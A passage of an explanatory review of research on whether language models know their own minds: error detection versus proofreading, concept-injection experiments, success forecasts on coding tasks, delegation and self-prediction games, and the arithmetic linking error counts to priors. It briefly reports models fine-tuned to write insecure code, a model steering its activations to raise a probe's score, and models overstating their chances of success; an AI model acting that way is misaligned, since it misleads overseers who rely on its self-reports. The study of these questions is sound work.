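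*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) found much the same for whole answers. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict whether their own answers and each other's were correct. When the models saw only the question, neither was much better than the other at predicting Qwen's successes or Llama's. When they also saw the answer, a model's strength mattered more than whether it had written the answer.

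These comparisons could miss a model's use of inside information. A model that got 17 × 4 wrong while writing may well get it wrong again while checking, whereas another model may get it right. This disadvantage could cancel out any advantage the model gets from access to its own activations. So if the two perform equally well, the model is no better than an outsider at checking its own work, but the two may still be using different information.

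### What an outside observer could not know

People have a special way of knowing their own minds, which philosophers call privileged access. A person can tell she is hungry without watching herself, while other people have to infer it from her behaviour. Researchers disagree about whether a language model needs anything like privileged access to count as introspective.

*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) proposes a "lightweight" definition, under which a model's report about an internal state is introspective if it is accurate and the state itself causes it. The paper's example is a model that writes a sentence and then correctly judges whether its temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model picks each token, is high or low.

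In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) object with an example. Someone takes a sleeping patient's temperature and shows her the thermometer when she wakes up. She correctly reports a fever, and the fever caused her report, but anyone in the room could have read the thermometer. They propose that introspection must give information about internal states more reliably than any process available to an outsider that uses the same amount of computation or less.

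They then tested four GPT and Gemini models on the temperature task. Models told to write a "crazy" sentence nearly always reported a high temperature, whatever the real setting, while models told to write a factual one reported a low temperature. Models that had just written a sentence were no better at judging its temperature than other models that saw only the instruction and the sentence, and neither group did better than chance.

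A model that rereads "17 × 4 = 78" and redoes the multiplication is checking text, which another model could do in the same way with the same amount of computation. Under the definition proposed by Song and colleagues, this is not introspection, even if the model catches every error it makes.

Other definitions are also reasonable. Some philosophers think that people answer "do I believe this?" just by considering whether it is true. On that view, answering "is my step right?" by checking the step could be ordinary self-knowledge. But the narrower definition is more useful for research on error detection, because only privileged access would give a model something that an outside checker doesn't already provide.

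Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, add the stricter requirement that the model can access the information through its internal states, while an observer who has only the input and output text cannot reliably recover it. To test whether models can use such information, the researchers had a model repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns. After each turn, they gave it a score that a probe calculated from its activations. The model's only instruction was to maximize the score.

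Because the sentence never changed, the model could raise its score only by changing its activations. Four models showed some statistically significant effects, but these were small and varied between models and sets of sentences. The experiment tests whether a model can control its activations, so a model could fail it and still be able to monitor them.

### Internal access without self-monitoring

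In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that privileged access is necessary but not sufficient for introspection. A language model uses its activations for everything it does. It uses them to classify a film review as positive, for example, but nobody would say that it is introspecting on how it represents the review.

They therefore add a second condition, second-order computation. The report must come from a representation about another of the model's representations, such as "my answer was a guess". They compare this with programs that can get descriptions of the values in their own memory and act on those descriptions, whereas an ordinary program just uses the values.

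A simple example shows why the second condition matters. Suppose a program prints "my activations were altered" whenever the overall size of a model's activations exceeds a threshold. Its reports could be very accurate, and nobody could match them from the text alone, but nothing in the program represents the model's state as a state. Binder and colleagues found that some fine-tuned models predict their own behaviour better than an outsider can, but this too may require only the usual computation.

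Singh and colleagues used these conditions to re-examine earlier evidence. In one experiment, Ji-An and colleagues had sorted sentences about moral and immoral acts into two groups according to a model's activations. The model saw labeled examples and then predicted the labels of new sentences, which looked like knowledge of its own activations.

Singh and colleagues trained classifiers on only the input embeddings, the numbers that stand for each token before the network processes it. These classifiers did as well as the model or better. The researchers also made labels with a probe trained on randomly shuffled data, so the labels still depended on the activations but no longer on what the sentences meant. With these labels, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the more common label.

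A second experiment had models choose one of three labels to report how strongly a fact they had learned competed with a false claim in the prompt. The models were right 42% to 54% of the time. Input-only classifiers, which saw only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", and not the claim itself, were right 48% to 57% of the time. In both experiments, the models could have succeeded without any privileged access.

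### Injected concepts

Concept injection avoids this problem because it changes a model's activations without changing the text. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded the activation pattern that Claude models produce for a word such as "dust", then added this pattern while the model was answering a prompt unrelated to that word. In the prompt, Lindsey told the model that researchers might inject thoughts and asked whether it noticed one.

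Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials at the most effective layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. Lindsey counted a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, so it could not have inferred the concept from its own words. The same injections did not make the model say yes to unrelated questions.

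This is much better evidence of privileged access than the temperature reports, although the model still failed in most trials. It is less clear whether the evidence meets the second condition. Lindsey says he did not directly demonstrate that the model represents its own state, and suggests a mechanism for detecting anomalies could explain the results.

Singh and colleagues point out that "someone has tampered with my activations" and "my state is unusual" were true in exactly the same trials. To separate the two claims, they added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept. This should put the model in an unusual state without any tampering.

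Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern when they had to choose between an injection and nothing, but they also often reported an injection when the prompt had caused the unusual state. When the researchers added a third option, that someone had manipulated the text, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) similarly argues that models detect an anomaly but cannot identify the injected concept.

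Lindsey can partly reply that Opus 4.1 named the concept in the trials he counted, and that Singh and colleagues could not inject concepts into Claude because only Anthropic has access to its activations. Singh and colleagues claim only that success in Lindsey's test doesn't establish introspection, not that models lack it. The anomaly detector may also matter outside such experiments. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) reports a moderate overlap between the attention heads involved in reporting injected signals and those involved in reporting naturally arising ones.

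### What would count as more than proofreading

One of Lindsey's other experiments comes closest to a model checking its own output. He asked the model to say the first word that came to mind on reading a sentence, but wrote an answer for it, such as "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say that, it usually called the word an accident. If he injected the pattern for "bread" into its activations on the earlier sentence, Opus 4.1 was more likely to claim that it had meant the word.

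Injecting the pattern after the answer had no such effect, and injecting an unrelated concept worked less well. A model that only reread the text would have given the same verdict every time, so this model's verdict depended partly on its activations before the word appeared.

The same idea could work for a reasoning step. A model might write 17 × 4 = 78 because it computed 78, or because it favoured 68 but random sampling picked 78. The text is the same in both cases, but the activations just before the number differ. Researchers could keep the text fixed and change those activations to favour either 68 or 78. If the model's confidence in the step were lower when the activations had favoured 68, it would be using more than the visible text.

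Another approach is to compare the model with an outside reader, but the reader has to be good. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) shows how much this matters, using a type of model that passes its activations through the same layers several times. Among answers that had not yet stated a result after 48 tokens, a probe on the activations predicted which would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758. A classifier based on surface features of the text scored 0.515, and one based on word frequencies scored 0.641.

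Across questions, a language model trained to read the same text predicted about as well as the probe. The probe seems to have a clear advantage only when that model is left out of the comparison. The activations still carried some signal for comparing two answers to the same question.

*Masked by Consensus* (2026) treats a model's activations as a mixture of public information, which any model could get from the question, and private information about the model's own state. Its method trains probes to predict a model's correctness from either its own activations or another model's. If this method were applied to reasoning steps, the other model would need to read the whole trace, since everything in the trace is public.

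The comparison should also run in both directions, because one model may simply be a better checker. Let $A_{ij}$ be the AUROC with which model $i$ separates wrong steps from correct ones in traces by model $j$. The average advantage of judging one's own traces is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(A_{11} - A_{21}) + (A_{22} - A_{12})\right].$$

Suppose model 1 scores 0.80 on its own traces and 0.75 on model 2's, while model 2 scores 0.70 on both. The writer then scores 0.10 higher than the other model on model 1's traces but 0.05 lower on model 2's, so the writer's average advantage is (0.10 − 0.05)/2 = 0.025. Most of the 0.10 gap comes from model 1 being the better checker.

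A model could pass all these tests and still fail the condition of second-order computation. For example, it might flag a step as doubtful whenever the tokens were improbable given its earlier activations. This would use information hidden from an outside reader, but it would still only detect surprise, much as the threshold rule does. The model would wrongly flag correct steps that were unusual and miss errors to which it had assigned high probability. Researchers could therefore test it on both improbable correct steps and probable wrong ones, to see whether it can distinguish steps it guessed from steps that merely look odd.

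Singh and colleagues doubt that behaviour alone can show whether a model checks itself or just checks text. They want evidence from inside the model of a monitoring process that researchers can separate from the process it monitors. Lee and colleagues found some of this evidence in a specialised model, which stopped verifying its answers when a few attention heads were disabled. However, those heads helped the model check whether it had reached a target given in the prompt, which an outside proofreader could also do.

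## What models know about their own abilities and tendencies

A model might be able to predict how often it succeeds at a given kind of task even if it checks its own steps no better than an outsider does. Such predictions help people decide, before the model starts, whether it should attempt a task. Researchers measure this ability by asking the model to forecast its chance of success.

### Forecasts on coding tasks

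Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked each model for the probability that it would solve each of 1,140 short Python programming tasks, and separately had it attempt them. The models came from Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families.

The researchers switched off hidden reasoning in the models that have it, because a model could otherwise have solved the whole task there and then reported how it went instead of predicting its success. The results therefore don't show how well these models predict their success when they can reason first.

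Every model was overconfident, predicting a higher success rate on average than it achieved. Most could still distinguish the tasks they would solve from those they would fail better than chance (AUROC above 0.5). More capable models were not generally less overconfident or better at making this distinction. Within the Claude family, however, each more capable model was less overconfident than the one before it, and AUROC seemed to improve too. Most Claude models still had a lower AUROC than several of the Llama and GPT models.

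As with P(IK), these AUROCs may mostly reflect how hard the problems are for models in general. Comparing attempts at the same problem can't settle this, because the forecast is the same for every attempt.

A model can forecast its average success rate correctly without knowing which tasks it will fail. It only needs to know roughly how often it succeeds at tasks of this kind, and the models' overconfidence also shows that none of them did.

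### Paid contracts with feedback

Models might learn their success rate if they see their own results. In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model a series of nine contracts to solve coding tasks. The model could decline a contract or accept it, in which case it earned $1 for a success and lost $1 for a failure. It gave a forecast for each contract before deciding, and its earlier decisions, programs and results stayed in the prompt. The researchers ran 512 such series, again without hidden reasoning.

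If a model's chance of success is $p$, accepting a contract earns $p - (1 - p) = 2p - 1$ dollars on average. A model that only wants to maximise its profit should therefore accept whenever $p$ is above 50%. The researchers chose the tasks so that the model could solve about half of them, which means that accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. If $T$ is the share of solvable tasks that a model accepts and $F$ is the share of unsolvable tasks that it accepts, its average profit per contract is

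$$\tfrac{1}{2}(T - F).$$

A perfect forecaster would accept only the solvable tasks and earn 50 cents per contract.

A model with good discrimination can still fail to make money if it is overconfident. Suppose a model forecasts a 95% chance of success on every task it can solve and 80% on every task it can't. Its AUROC is 1.0, but it accepts every task and earns nothing. If it lowered all its forecasts by 40 percentage points, it would earn the maximum, though its AUROC would stay the same.

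By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of the offers, and its profits had risen. Its AUROC hadn't improved, so the gain came mainly from being more selective. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its forecasts or its acceptance rate, and its profit stayed near zero. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also learned to make considerably more money, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models.

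Sonnet 3.5's acceptance rate also fell much more than its forecasts did, which Barkan and colleagues attribute to risk aversion. If a model accepts a contract only when its forecast is above 75%, a small drop in its forecasts can make it decline many contracts. The models' decisions were consistent with their stated probabilities and some dislike of risk, so the forecasts seem to reflect something that guides those decisions. Experience made some models more careful, but none fully corrected its estimate of how often it succeeds. Even on the ninth contract, every model's average forecast was above 50%.

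### Confidence during a long task

The third experiment used 499 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, leaving out one that had a technical fault. In each task, a model has to fix a real problem in a software project. The experiment tested ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic, counting GPT-5.1 with and without reasoning separately. A model could make up to 70 tool calls, such as opening a file or running a program. After each call, it estimated the probability that it would eventually succeed, and it gave a final estimate after submitting its work.

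Most models' estimates didn't improve during an attempt, even though the models could see how it was going. Only four of the ten had a significantly higher AUROC after finishing than at the first step: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1, and GPT-5.1 without reasoning. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. The reasoning models did no better than the others and sometimes worse, which surprised the researchers.

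The Sonnet models' AUROC rose early in the tasks and then fell below where it had started. Their confidence grew quickly on tasks they went on to solve and slowly on tasks they went on to fail. Suppose a model's confidence rises from 70% to 90% within ten steps on the first kind of task and within forty on the second. Its confidence separates the two kinds clearly at step ten but no longer does at step forty, when both are at 90%. The models seem to treat the amount of work they have done as a sign of progress. Several Sonnet models regained much of their ability to tell successes from failures when the researchers asked them to reflect on the finished work, so they could apparently use some information about failure that their running estimates had missed.

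Some attempts marked as failures may have been correct. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 tasks in this benchmark that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 tasks, or a sixth of the benchmark) had tests that reject correct solutions. If a model solves such a task with high stated confidence, the faulty test makes it look overconfident. These labeling errors also tend to push the AUROC towards 0.5. They matter less for comparisons between the start and end of the same attempts, because both estimates have the same label.

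Barkan and colleagues did not test people on these tasks, but they cite work by Cash and colleagues on trivia and hand-drawn pictures, in which models were generally about as good as people, or better, at judging when their answers were right.

### Letting a teammate answer

A forecast requires a model to express its confidence as a number, which it may do badly even when it has useful information. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, avoids numbers by using a method from animal research, in which the animal can skip a trial when it is unsure. In his Delegate Game, a model sees a hard question and either answers it or passes it to a teammate, with the aim of getting as many right answers as possible as a team. The prompt includes an invented record of earlier questions, from which the model can work out how good the teammate is.

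Ackerman had already given the models the same questions in an ordinary test. He used 447 scientific reasoning questions and 500 factual questions, each set in a multiple-choice and a short-answer version. He then measured whether models tended to answer the questions they had got right before and delegate those they had got wrong.

A model could do this by recognising questions that look difficult, so Ackerman used partial correlations, which remove the part of the relationship explained by other variables, including the question's subject, its length and how difficult people had rated it. Many models still showed a significant relationship, but the highest partial correlation across 17 models and four sets of questions was only 0.3, where 1 would be perfect.

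That measure is harsh on a model that is sure of a wrong answer, because it may be reading its own confidence correctly. For models that report token probabilities, Ackerman therefore also used entropy, which measures how uncertain a model was between the options:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of option $i$. Entropy is zero if one option has all the probability and highest if all options are equally likely. The partial correlation between entropy and the decision reached almost 0.5 for the best model.

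In this analysis, Ackerman also controlled for each model's estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. So the models weren't just delegating questions they estimated to be hard for people. However, some questions may be hard for language models in general but not for people, and this control wouldn't account for that difficulty.

The models also relied heavily on misleading cues. Nearly 30% of the question features that significantly predicted delegation did so in the wrong direction. For example, several models were more likely to delegate factual questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's team scored higher than its better member would have alone, with gains of 5.4 percentage points on the multiple-choice science questions and 8.6 on the short-answer factual ones.

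*Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an earlier report on the same game, shows that the results depend heavily on how self-knowledge is measured. Eight of 11 models improved their accuracy by delegating on the multiple-choice science questions, but only two did on the short-answer factual questions. When the researchers correlated each decision with whether the model had previously answered that question correctly, most models did better than chance on every set. Some had useful information about which questions they could answer but delegated too often or too rarely to benefit from it. The overconfident models in the contracts experiment lost money because of the same problem.

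### When a self-knowledge score measures something else

*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler test called knowledge boundary. The model attempts each of 453 expert-level questions, mostly from science and mathematics, five times. In a separate conversation, the researchers show it the question again and ask whether it can answer correctly. The model gets credit for a yes if its answer was right and for a no if its answer was wrong.

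This score is difficult to interpret because it depends on how often the model is right. Suppose a model answers a fraction $a$ of the questions correctly and says yes to a fraction $y$ of them, without any idea of which ones it can answer. Its expected score is

$$a\,y + (1 - a)(1 - y).$$

If $a$ is 20%, always saying yes scores 20% and always saying no scores 80%. Tossing a coin scores 50% on average, whatever $a$ is. Li and colleagues list a random baseline of 20.2%, far below the 50% from a coin toss, so beating this baseline is not evidence of self-knowledge.

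In the comparison of people and models, the only self-awareness task that people took was knowledge boundary, and the models' scores listed for that comparison appear to be for this task alone. They range from 23.6% for Claude 3 Haiku to 65.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning, and 13 of the 18 models scored below 50%. We should expect scores that low from models that usually say yes and are usually wrong, so the scores fit with the overconfidence that Barkan and colleagues found. GPT-5 scored 56.3% with reasoning and 32.8% without, but reasoning could have raised the score just by helping the model answer more questions correctly.

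Li and colleagues also report that even the weakest group of people beat the median model by 50.6% on self-awareness. That figure is less striking because it includes a test of recognising one's own writing, on which the researchers gave people a fixed score of 100% after all three people in a pilot got full marks.

A ranking task avoids the problem of overconfidence, since a model that overrates its chances equally on every question can still put the questions in the right order. In *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (Ezra, Weizman and Azaria, 2025), a model sorts four general-knowledge and reasoning questions from easiest to hardest for itself. Questions it answers correctly count as easier than those it gets wrong, and if two questions have the same result, the one with the shorter response counts as easier. The score is the share of pairs in the right order, so guessing gives 50%.

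Larger models scored around 70% on 250 groups of questions, and smaller ones scored around 60%. Four reasoning models averaged 68.3%, almost the same as the 68.7% for four comparable models without reasoning. But the reasoning models answered more of the individual questions correctly (88.2% against 80.1%).

These scores are weaker evidence about ability than they seem. If a model gets 88.2% of questions right and its errors are spread evenly, it gets both questions right in about 78% of pairs. In those pairs, the length of the responses decides the order. The reasoning models were therefore mostly predicting how much they would write, which is a tendency. A model could do fairly well by knowing that algebra takes more writing than geography.

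### Predicting one's own answers

The usual way to test a model's knowledge of its tendencies is to ask what it would do in some situation and then see what it does. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder and colleagues used examples of a model's own behaviour to train it to predict properties of its answers without writing the answers first. They also trained a second model to predict the first model's behaviour from the same examples, but the first model predicted itself better.

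Because both models had seen the same examples, the first must have had some advantage that the examples didn't provide. Its predictions also stayed accurate when the researchers changed its behaviour with further training. The method worked on simple tasks but failed on more complex ones.

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, tested models without training them first. Their benchmark, Introspect-Bench, has 796 items in four tasks, and the model can't write out its reasoning before making its prediction:

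- In the word task, the model predicts a particular word of its own answer, such as the third.
- In the dilemma task, it predicts how it would choose between two actions after thinking the problem through.
- In the prompt task, it works out which of several similar questions led it to write a given text.
- In the clue task, it writes clues for a secret word, which a fresh copy of the model then has to guess.

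Overall, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). This is weaker evidence than the result from Binder and colleagues, because the other models had no examples of the target model's behaviour to learn from and so were easier to outperform.

The advantage also seems to vary between tasks. The paper lists an average for self-prediction alongside the scores of ten models. That average is higher than the mean of the ten scores on the word task (54.6% against 52.3%) and the dilemma task (68.7% against 62.5%), but lower on the prompt task (39.1% against 43.4%) and the clue task (94.4% against 95.3%). If these comparisons are suitable, models have an advantage in predicting what they are about to do, but not in recognising what led to something they wrote.

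For the dilemmas, Naphade and colleagues had models reason through each case ten times and averaged the probabilities they gave to the two actions. They compared this average, $p$, with two answers given without reasoning: the model's prediction of what it would decide after reasoning, and its immediate opinion on the dilemma. To measure how far an answer $q$ is from $p$, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

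$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i},$$

which is zero when the two match. If a model gives action A 80% after reasoning, a prediction of 70% has a divergence of 0.03, while an immediate opinion of 40% has a divergence of 0.33. GPT-5.2's predictions were much closer than its immediate opinions to what it decided after reasoning.

The researchers conclude that models have access to their long-term behaviour without simulating it in full. However, this measure penalises extreme answers heavily. If a model usually ends up near 50%, an immediate opinion of 95% has a divergence of 0.83, while a cautious 70% has a divergence of 0.09. A model could get closer just by guessing that careful thought makes people less certain. When the researchers asked a different model, Qwen3-32B, for a prediction, it spread its attention more widely over the text, which they suggest leads to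 a broader analysis of the dilemma. This may also weaken their conclusion, since it would mean the model was thinking harder about the dilemma rather than about itself.

### Avoiding an answer it can't see

Ackerman's Second Chance Game tests whether a model can use a prediction about itself. The model sees a question it answered in the ordinary test, without its answer. It is told the answer was wrong, whether or not this is true, and asked for a different one. To succeed reliably, the model has to predict the answer it would normally give and avoid it.

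Models sometimes change their answers just because the wording of a prompt has changed. Ackerman measured how often this happened by telling them instead that their earlier response had been lost. If $c_{\text{game}}$ is the share of answers that change in the game and $c_{\text{neutral}}$ is the share that change under the neutral wording, the score is

$$\frac{c_{\text{game}} - c_{\text{neutral}}}{1 - c_{\text{neutral}}}.$$

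A model that changes 20% of its answers under the neutral wording and 60% in the game scores 0.5, about the highest score any model got.

A model could change its answer without knowing what it was, by choosing at random, picking something implausible, or making its choices noisier. Ackerman checked for each of these. Models that chose at random would do no better than chance on questions they had previously got wrong, but the models that succeeded in the game did better. A model avoiding its first choice should often move to its second, and most models did. In the earlier report, four models did this 43.5% to 73.1% of the time when they changed their answer.

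Three models, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini, passed all these checks on both sets of questions. Several other models gave more random answers during the game, so added noise could explain their success. Even the best models kept their original answer far too often. Picking one of the four options at random would change the answer 75% of the time, and every model changed its answer much less often than that.

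Ezra and colleagues tested two other tendencies. In one test, a model lists five words that it associates with a target word. In a separate session, it sees some options and says which it would have listed. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, judged 63% of the options correctly. The models said yes far too often. Because most of the options weren't on their lists, a program that always said no would also have scored above 50%.

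In the other test, researchers ask a model whether it would answer each of about 1,000 requests, some harmless and some about crime or danger. They then make each request and have the model judge whether its response provides an answer. On this test o4-mini did much better, with a score of about 89%, as implied by its 73% average across the benchmark's three tests. Most models erred mainly by predicting that they would refuse requests they then answered.

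Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 32% on this test, well below chance. This doesn't necessarily show that it had false beliefs about itself, because the researchers counted badly formatted replies as wrong. A model would also have lost marks for a correct prediction if it misjudged whether its response was an answer.

### Describing a habit that came from training

A model can also describe its own tendencies in general terms. In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) trained models on examples of a behaviour, such as making risky financial choices or writing insecure code. The models could describe the behaviour afterward, even though the examples never did. For instance, a model trained to write insecure code described its code as insecure.

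Describing a general tendency is different from predicting a single answer. A question such as "do you take risks?" doesn't present a specific choice, so the model can't answer by considering what it would choose. The training must have changed both what the model does and what it says about itself.

These two changes could have a common cause. Training on risky choices might make a model favour anything that sounds bold, including the word "bold" when someone asks it to describe itself. The description would be accurate, but it would not be based on knowledge of the model's own behaviour. Researchers could test for such knowledge by training a model on a habit that varies by topic, such as taking risks with money but not with health, and seeing whether it describes the difference.

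Naphade and colleagues found a similar effect on a much smaller scale. They trained Qwen3-8B on 500 questions to use arbitrary labels as the first or second word of its answers. The training didn't include any questions about the model's own behavior. But when they later gave it a question and asked what the first or second word of its answer would be, it named the right label more often than before. They think this explains how models learn to predict themselves without being trained to do so. However, they restricted the model's output to the 50 possible labels, so it may simply have produced the label it had learned to write after a familiar question.

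### Three explanations for a correct prediction

Suppose a user asks a model which of two bets it would choose, and it correctly says the safer one. It could be relying on general facts about language models. Barkan and colleagues cite studies that found them to be risk averse, and the model could have learned this from its training data. It could also consider the two bets as if it were choosing, notice that it favours the safer one, and report that. Or it could already have information about itself, such as that it avoids risk, and apply this to the question.

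Models can pass some tests of self-awareness using only general facts about language models. For example, *AwarenessBench* asks models whether they need three meals a day to live, and the right answer is the same for every language model. On such questions, models on average closed 62% of the gap between guessing and a perfect score, more than on almost any other task in the benchmark. Li and colleagues suspect that models learn many of these answers from developers' safety training and default instructions.

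General facts are not enough to explain the main result from Binder and colleagues, because the second model had the same facts and also had examples of the first model's behaviour. Simulation explains the result well, because the first model will produce the answer itself and can process the question in nearly the same way when it makes its prediction, whereas the second model would process it differently. Simulation also explains why predictions stayed accurate after the model's behaviour changed, and why they failed on complex tasks, where a model would have to run through a long answer internally.

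The Second Chance Game has much the same explanation. A model can compute its usual answer internally and then give a different one, without needing to predict the usual answer in advance.

Whether simulation counts as self-knowledge depends partly on the definition. Simulation can give a model accurate beliefs about what it will do, even in situations nobody has described to it, but the model needs a specific question to start from. A model couldn't use it to learn how often it gives way to users who insist on something false, unless it imagined many such conversations and counted. Similarly, a model can't learn its success rate by trying problems internally if it can't tell whether its answers are right.

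Simulation also isn't very reliable. In the association test, o4-mini got only 63%, even though it could have written a new list in its hidden reasoning and compared it with the options. Its lists may vary from one session to the next, which would limit how well anyone could predict them.

The self-descriptions in *Tell me about yourself* are the best evidence here that models already have information about their tendencies, because the models had no specific choice to simulate. But researchers had deliberately trained the models to have these habits, which may be stronger and more uniform than those acquired in ordinary training.

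### Do the two kinds of self-knowledge go together?

A model that knew itself well in general should be good at judging both its abilities and its tendencies. Ackerman's two games offer the best comparison because they use the same questions. Models that did well in one game did not reliably do well in the other. GPT-4.1 was one of three models that passed every check in the Second Chance Game, but in the earlier report it was surprisingly weak at deciding when to delegate. Ackerman concludes that anticipating an answer is a separate skill from judging confidence, and a rarer one.

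This could partly reflect how the models behave in the game. OpenAI's models were nearly always biased towards answering questions themselves, even when delegating would have been better, which could hide some of what they know about their abilities. The measure that uses correctness also penalizes a model whose confidence poorly predicts whether it is right.

In the results from Ezra and colleagues, too, models that did well on one test didn't always do well on another. Gemini 2.5 Pro put 71% of pairs in the right order in the difficulty test and 32% in the refusal test. o4-mini, which had the best scores for predicting associations and refusals, ranked difficulty less accurately than GPT-4.1 (67% against 73%). But the difficulty test is a poor way to check whether knowledge of abilities goes with knowledge of tendencies, because it depends so much on the length of responses.

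A model that is good at predicting one of its tendencies isn't consistently good at predicting others. In Introspect-Bench, Llama 3.3 70B had the highest scores for predicting its words and its decisions after reasoning, but it scored only 42.2% on recognising which question had led to a text, compared with 60.7% for Grok 4.1 Fast. These results are easier to explain if models use different methods for different questions than if they rely on a single, accurate self-model.

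It is unclear whether this is still true of the strongest models in 2026. The newest models in these studies are GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, and their developers have since released several successors. Earlier trends were mixed. Ackerman found that newer models generally did better in both games, and forecasts improved across the Claude family. But Barkan and colleagues found no such trend for Llama or GPT models, and Ezra and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's general ability and how well it predicted itself.

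## Can a system have one kind of awareness without the other?

It is easy to imagine a model that knows which problems are hard for it but detects none of its failures, or one that checks its answers perfectly but forecasts the same chance of success for every problem. A critic might reply that no real system would stay like this, because a system that noticed its errors would learn how often it makes them, and one that didn't know its error rate couldn't tell which of its doubts to take seriously. Some arithmetic helps show how far each claim is true.

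### Counting one's own errors

Suppose a model checks each step it writes and flags the ones that look wrong. Let $p$ be its true error rate, $h$ its hit rate (the share of wrong steps it flags) and $f$ its false-alarm rate (the share of correct steps it flags). The share of all steps that it flags is then

$$q = ph + (1 - p)f,$$

and solving for the error rate gives

$$p = \frac{q - f}{h - f}.$$

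If the model has a hit rate of 0.7 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1, and it flags 22 steps out of 100, its error rate is (0.22 − 0.1) / (0.7 − 0.1) = 0.2. It made 20 errors and flagged 14 of them, along with 8 of the 80 correct steps. The model can work out its error rate without knowing which flags were right. On this view, self-knowledge is just error detection added up over many steps.

The correction for misses and false alarms matters, even though the raw share of flagged steps in this example, 22%, happens to be close to the true error rate. If the model made errors in only 2% of its steps, it would flag 11.2% of all its steps. Without the correction, it would estimate its error rate at more than five times the true value.

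To make the correction, the model has to know $h$ and $f$, which are also standing properties of itself. If it wrongly believed that its false-alarm rate was 20%, it would infer an error rate of 4% from the same 22 flags. It can't work out $h$ and $f$ from the flags alone, because many combinations of the three rates produce 22 flags. Someone would have to tell it which steps were wrong, and then it could count its errors directly. The argument therefore depends on the model already having some self-knowledge.

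The method also needs a fairly good detector. With the rates above, 100 steps give an estimate of $p$ with a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B did much worse in Theron's study. Its on-track rating fell by at least 10 points at 8.7% of first errors and 4.1% of matching correct steps. If we treat those falls as flags and assume an error rate of 20%, even 1,000 independent steps would give a standard error of about 15 points. Phi-4's rating never fell that far at an error or a matching correct step, so no number of steps would help.

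Even with a good detector, a system has to remember its flags to count them. A language model's weights usually stay the same while people use it, and a new conversation usually starts without the text of earlier ones. The model could count its flags within one long conversation, but it would lose the count when the conversation ended unless a developer stored it. The models that learned from feedback over nine contracts could do so only because Barkan and colleagues kept the earlier results in the prompt.

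A model's errors can have a lasting effect on it during reinforcement learning, but a separate program usually determines which attempts failed. The model could learn from those results where it tends to go wrong without ever noticing an error itself. P(IK), a model's estimate of the probability that it knows the answer to a question, came from training on results of this kind.

Error detection is therefore one source of self-knowledge among others, and it can tell a model only about its abilities. A model that prefers the safer of two bets isn't making an error, so counting its errors would not reveal the preference.

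### How much to trust an alarm

The opposite argument is that a model can't detect errors properly without self-knowledge. Suppose the same model flags a step. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the step is wrong is

$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{ph}{ph + (1 - p)f}.$$

If the model makes errors in 20% of steps of this kind, the chance is 0.14 / 0.22, or 64%. If it makes errors in only 2% of them, the chance is 0.014 / 0.112, or 12.5%. The alarm is equally good in both cases, but how likely it is to be right depends on the prior, the probability of an error before the alarm.

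This difference affects what the model should do. In Theron's experiment without the extra instruction, flagging Llama's steps would help overall only if more than 56% of the flags were correct, so flags that are right 64% of the time would help and flags that are right 12.5% of the time would not. A model that knew it was bad at multiplication and good at addition could recheck a product it doubted and ignore an equally strong doubt about a sum.

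But the prior mostly affects the probability that a model should assign to an error, not the model's ability to separate wrong steps from correct ones. Whatever the prior, a flag multiplies the odds of an error by $h/f$, which is 7 here. The odds rise from 1:4 to 7:4 in the first case and from 1:49 to 1:7 in the second. A model with a badly mistaken prior would be poorly calibrated because it would state the wrong probabilities, but it would still rate flagged steps as more doubtful than unflagged steps of the same kind, so its AUROC among those steps would not suffer.

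The prior does matter when comparing different kinds of step. If the model gets half of its steps wrong on some hard kind of problem, an unflagged step there has a 25% chance of being wrong. That is twice the chance for a flagged step of a kind the model gets wrong 2% of the time.

A strong check makes the prior much less important. Suppose that redoing a multiplication catches 99% of wrong products and rejects only one correct product in a thousand. A flagged product would then be wrong 95% of the time at the 2% error rate and over 99% of the time at the 20% rate.

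The prior also doesn't have to come from self-knowledge. If most solvers make mistakes in long multiplication, a model could base the prior on that fact, and so could a stranger marking its work.

Each argument shows that one ability can help the other. A count of flags can improve a model's estimate of its error rate, and that estimate can help the model decide which flags to act on. But the two abilities are still different, because a model can learn its error rate from someone else's marking, and it can rank its steps well without knowing how often it goes wrong.

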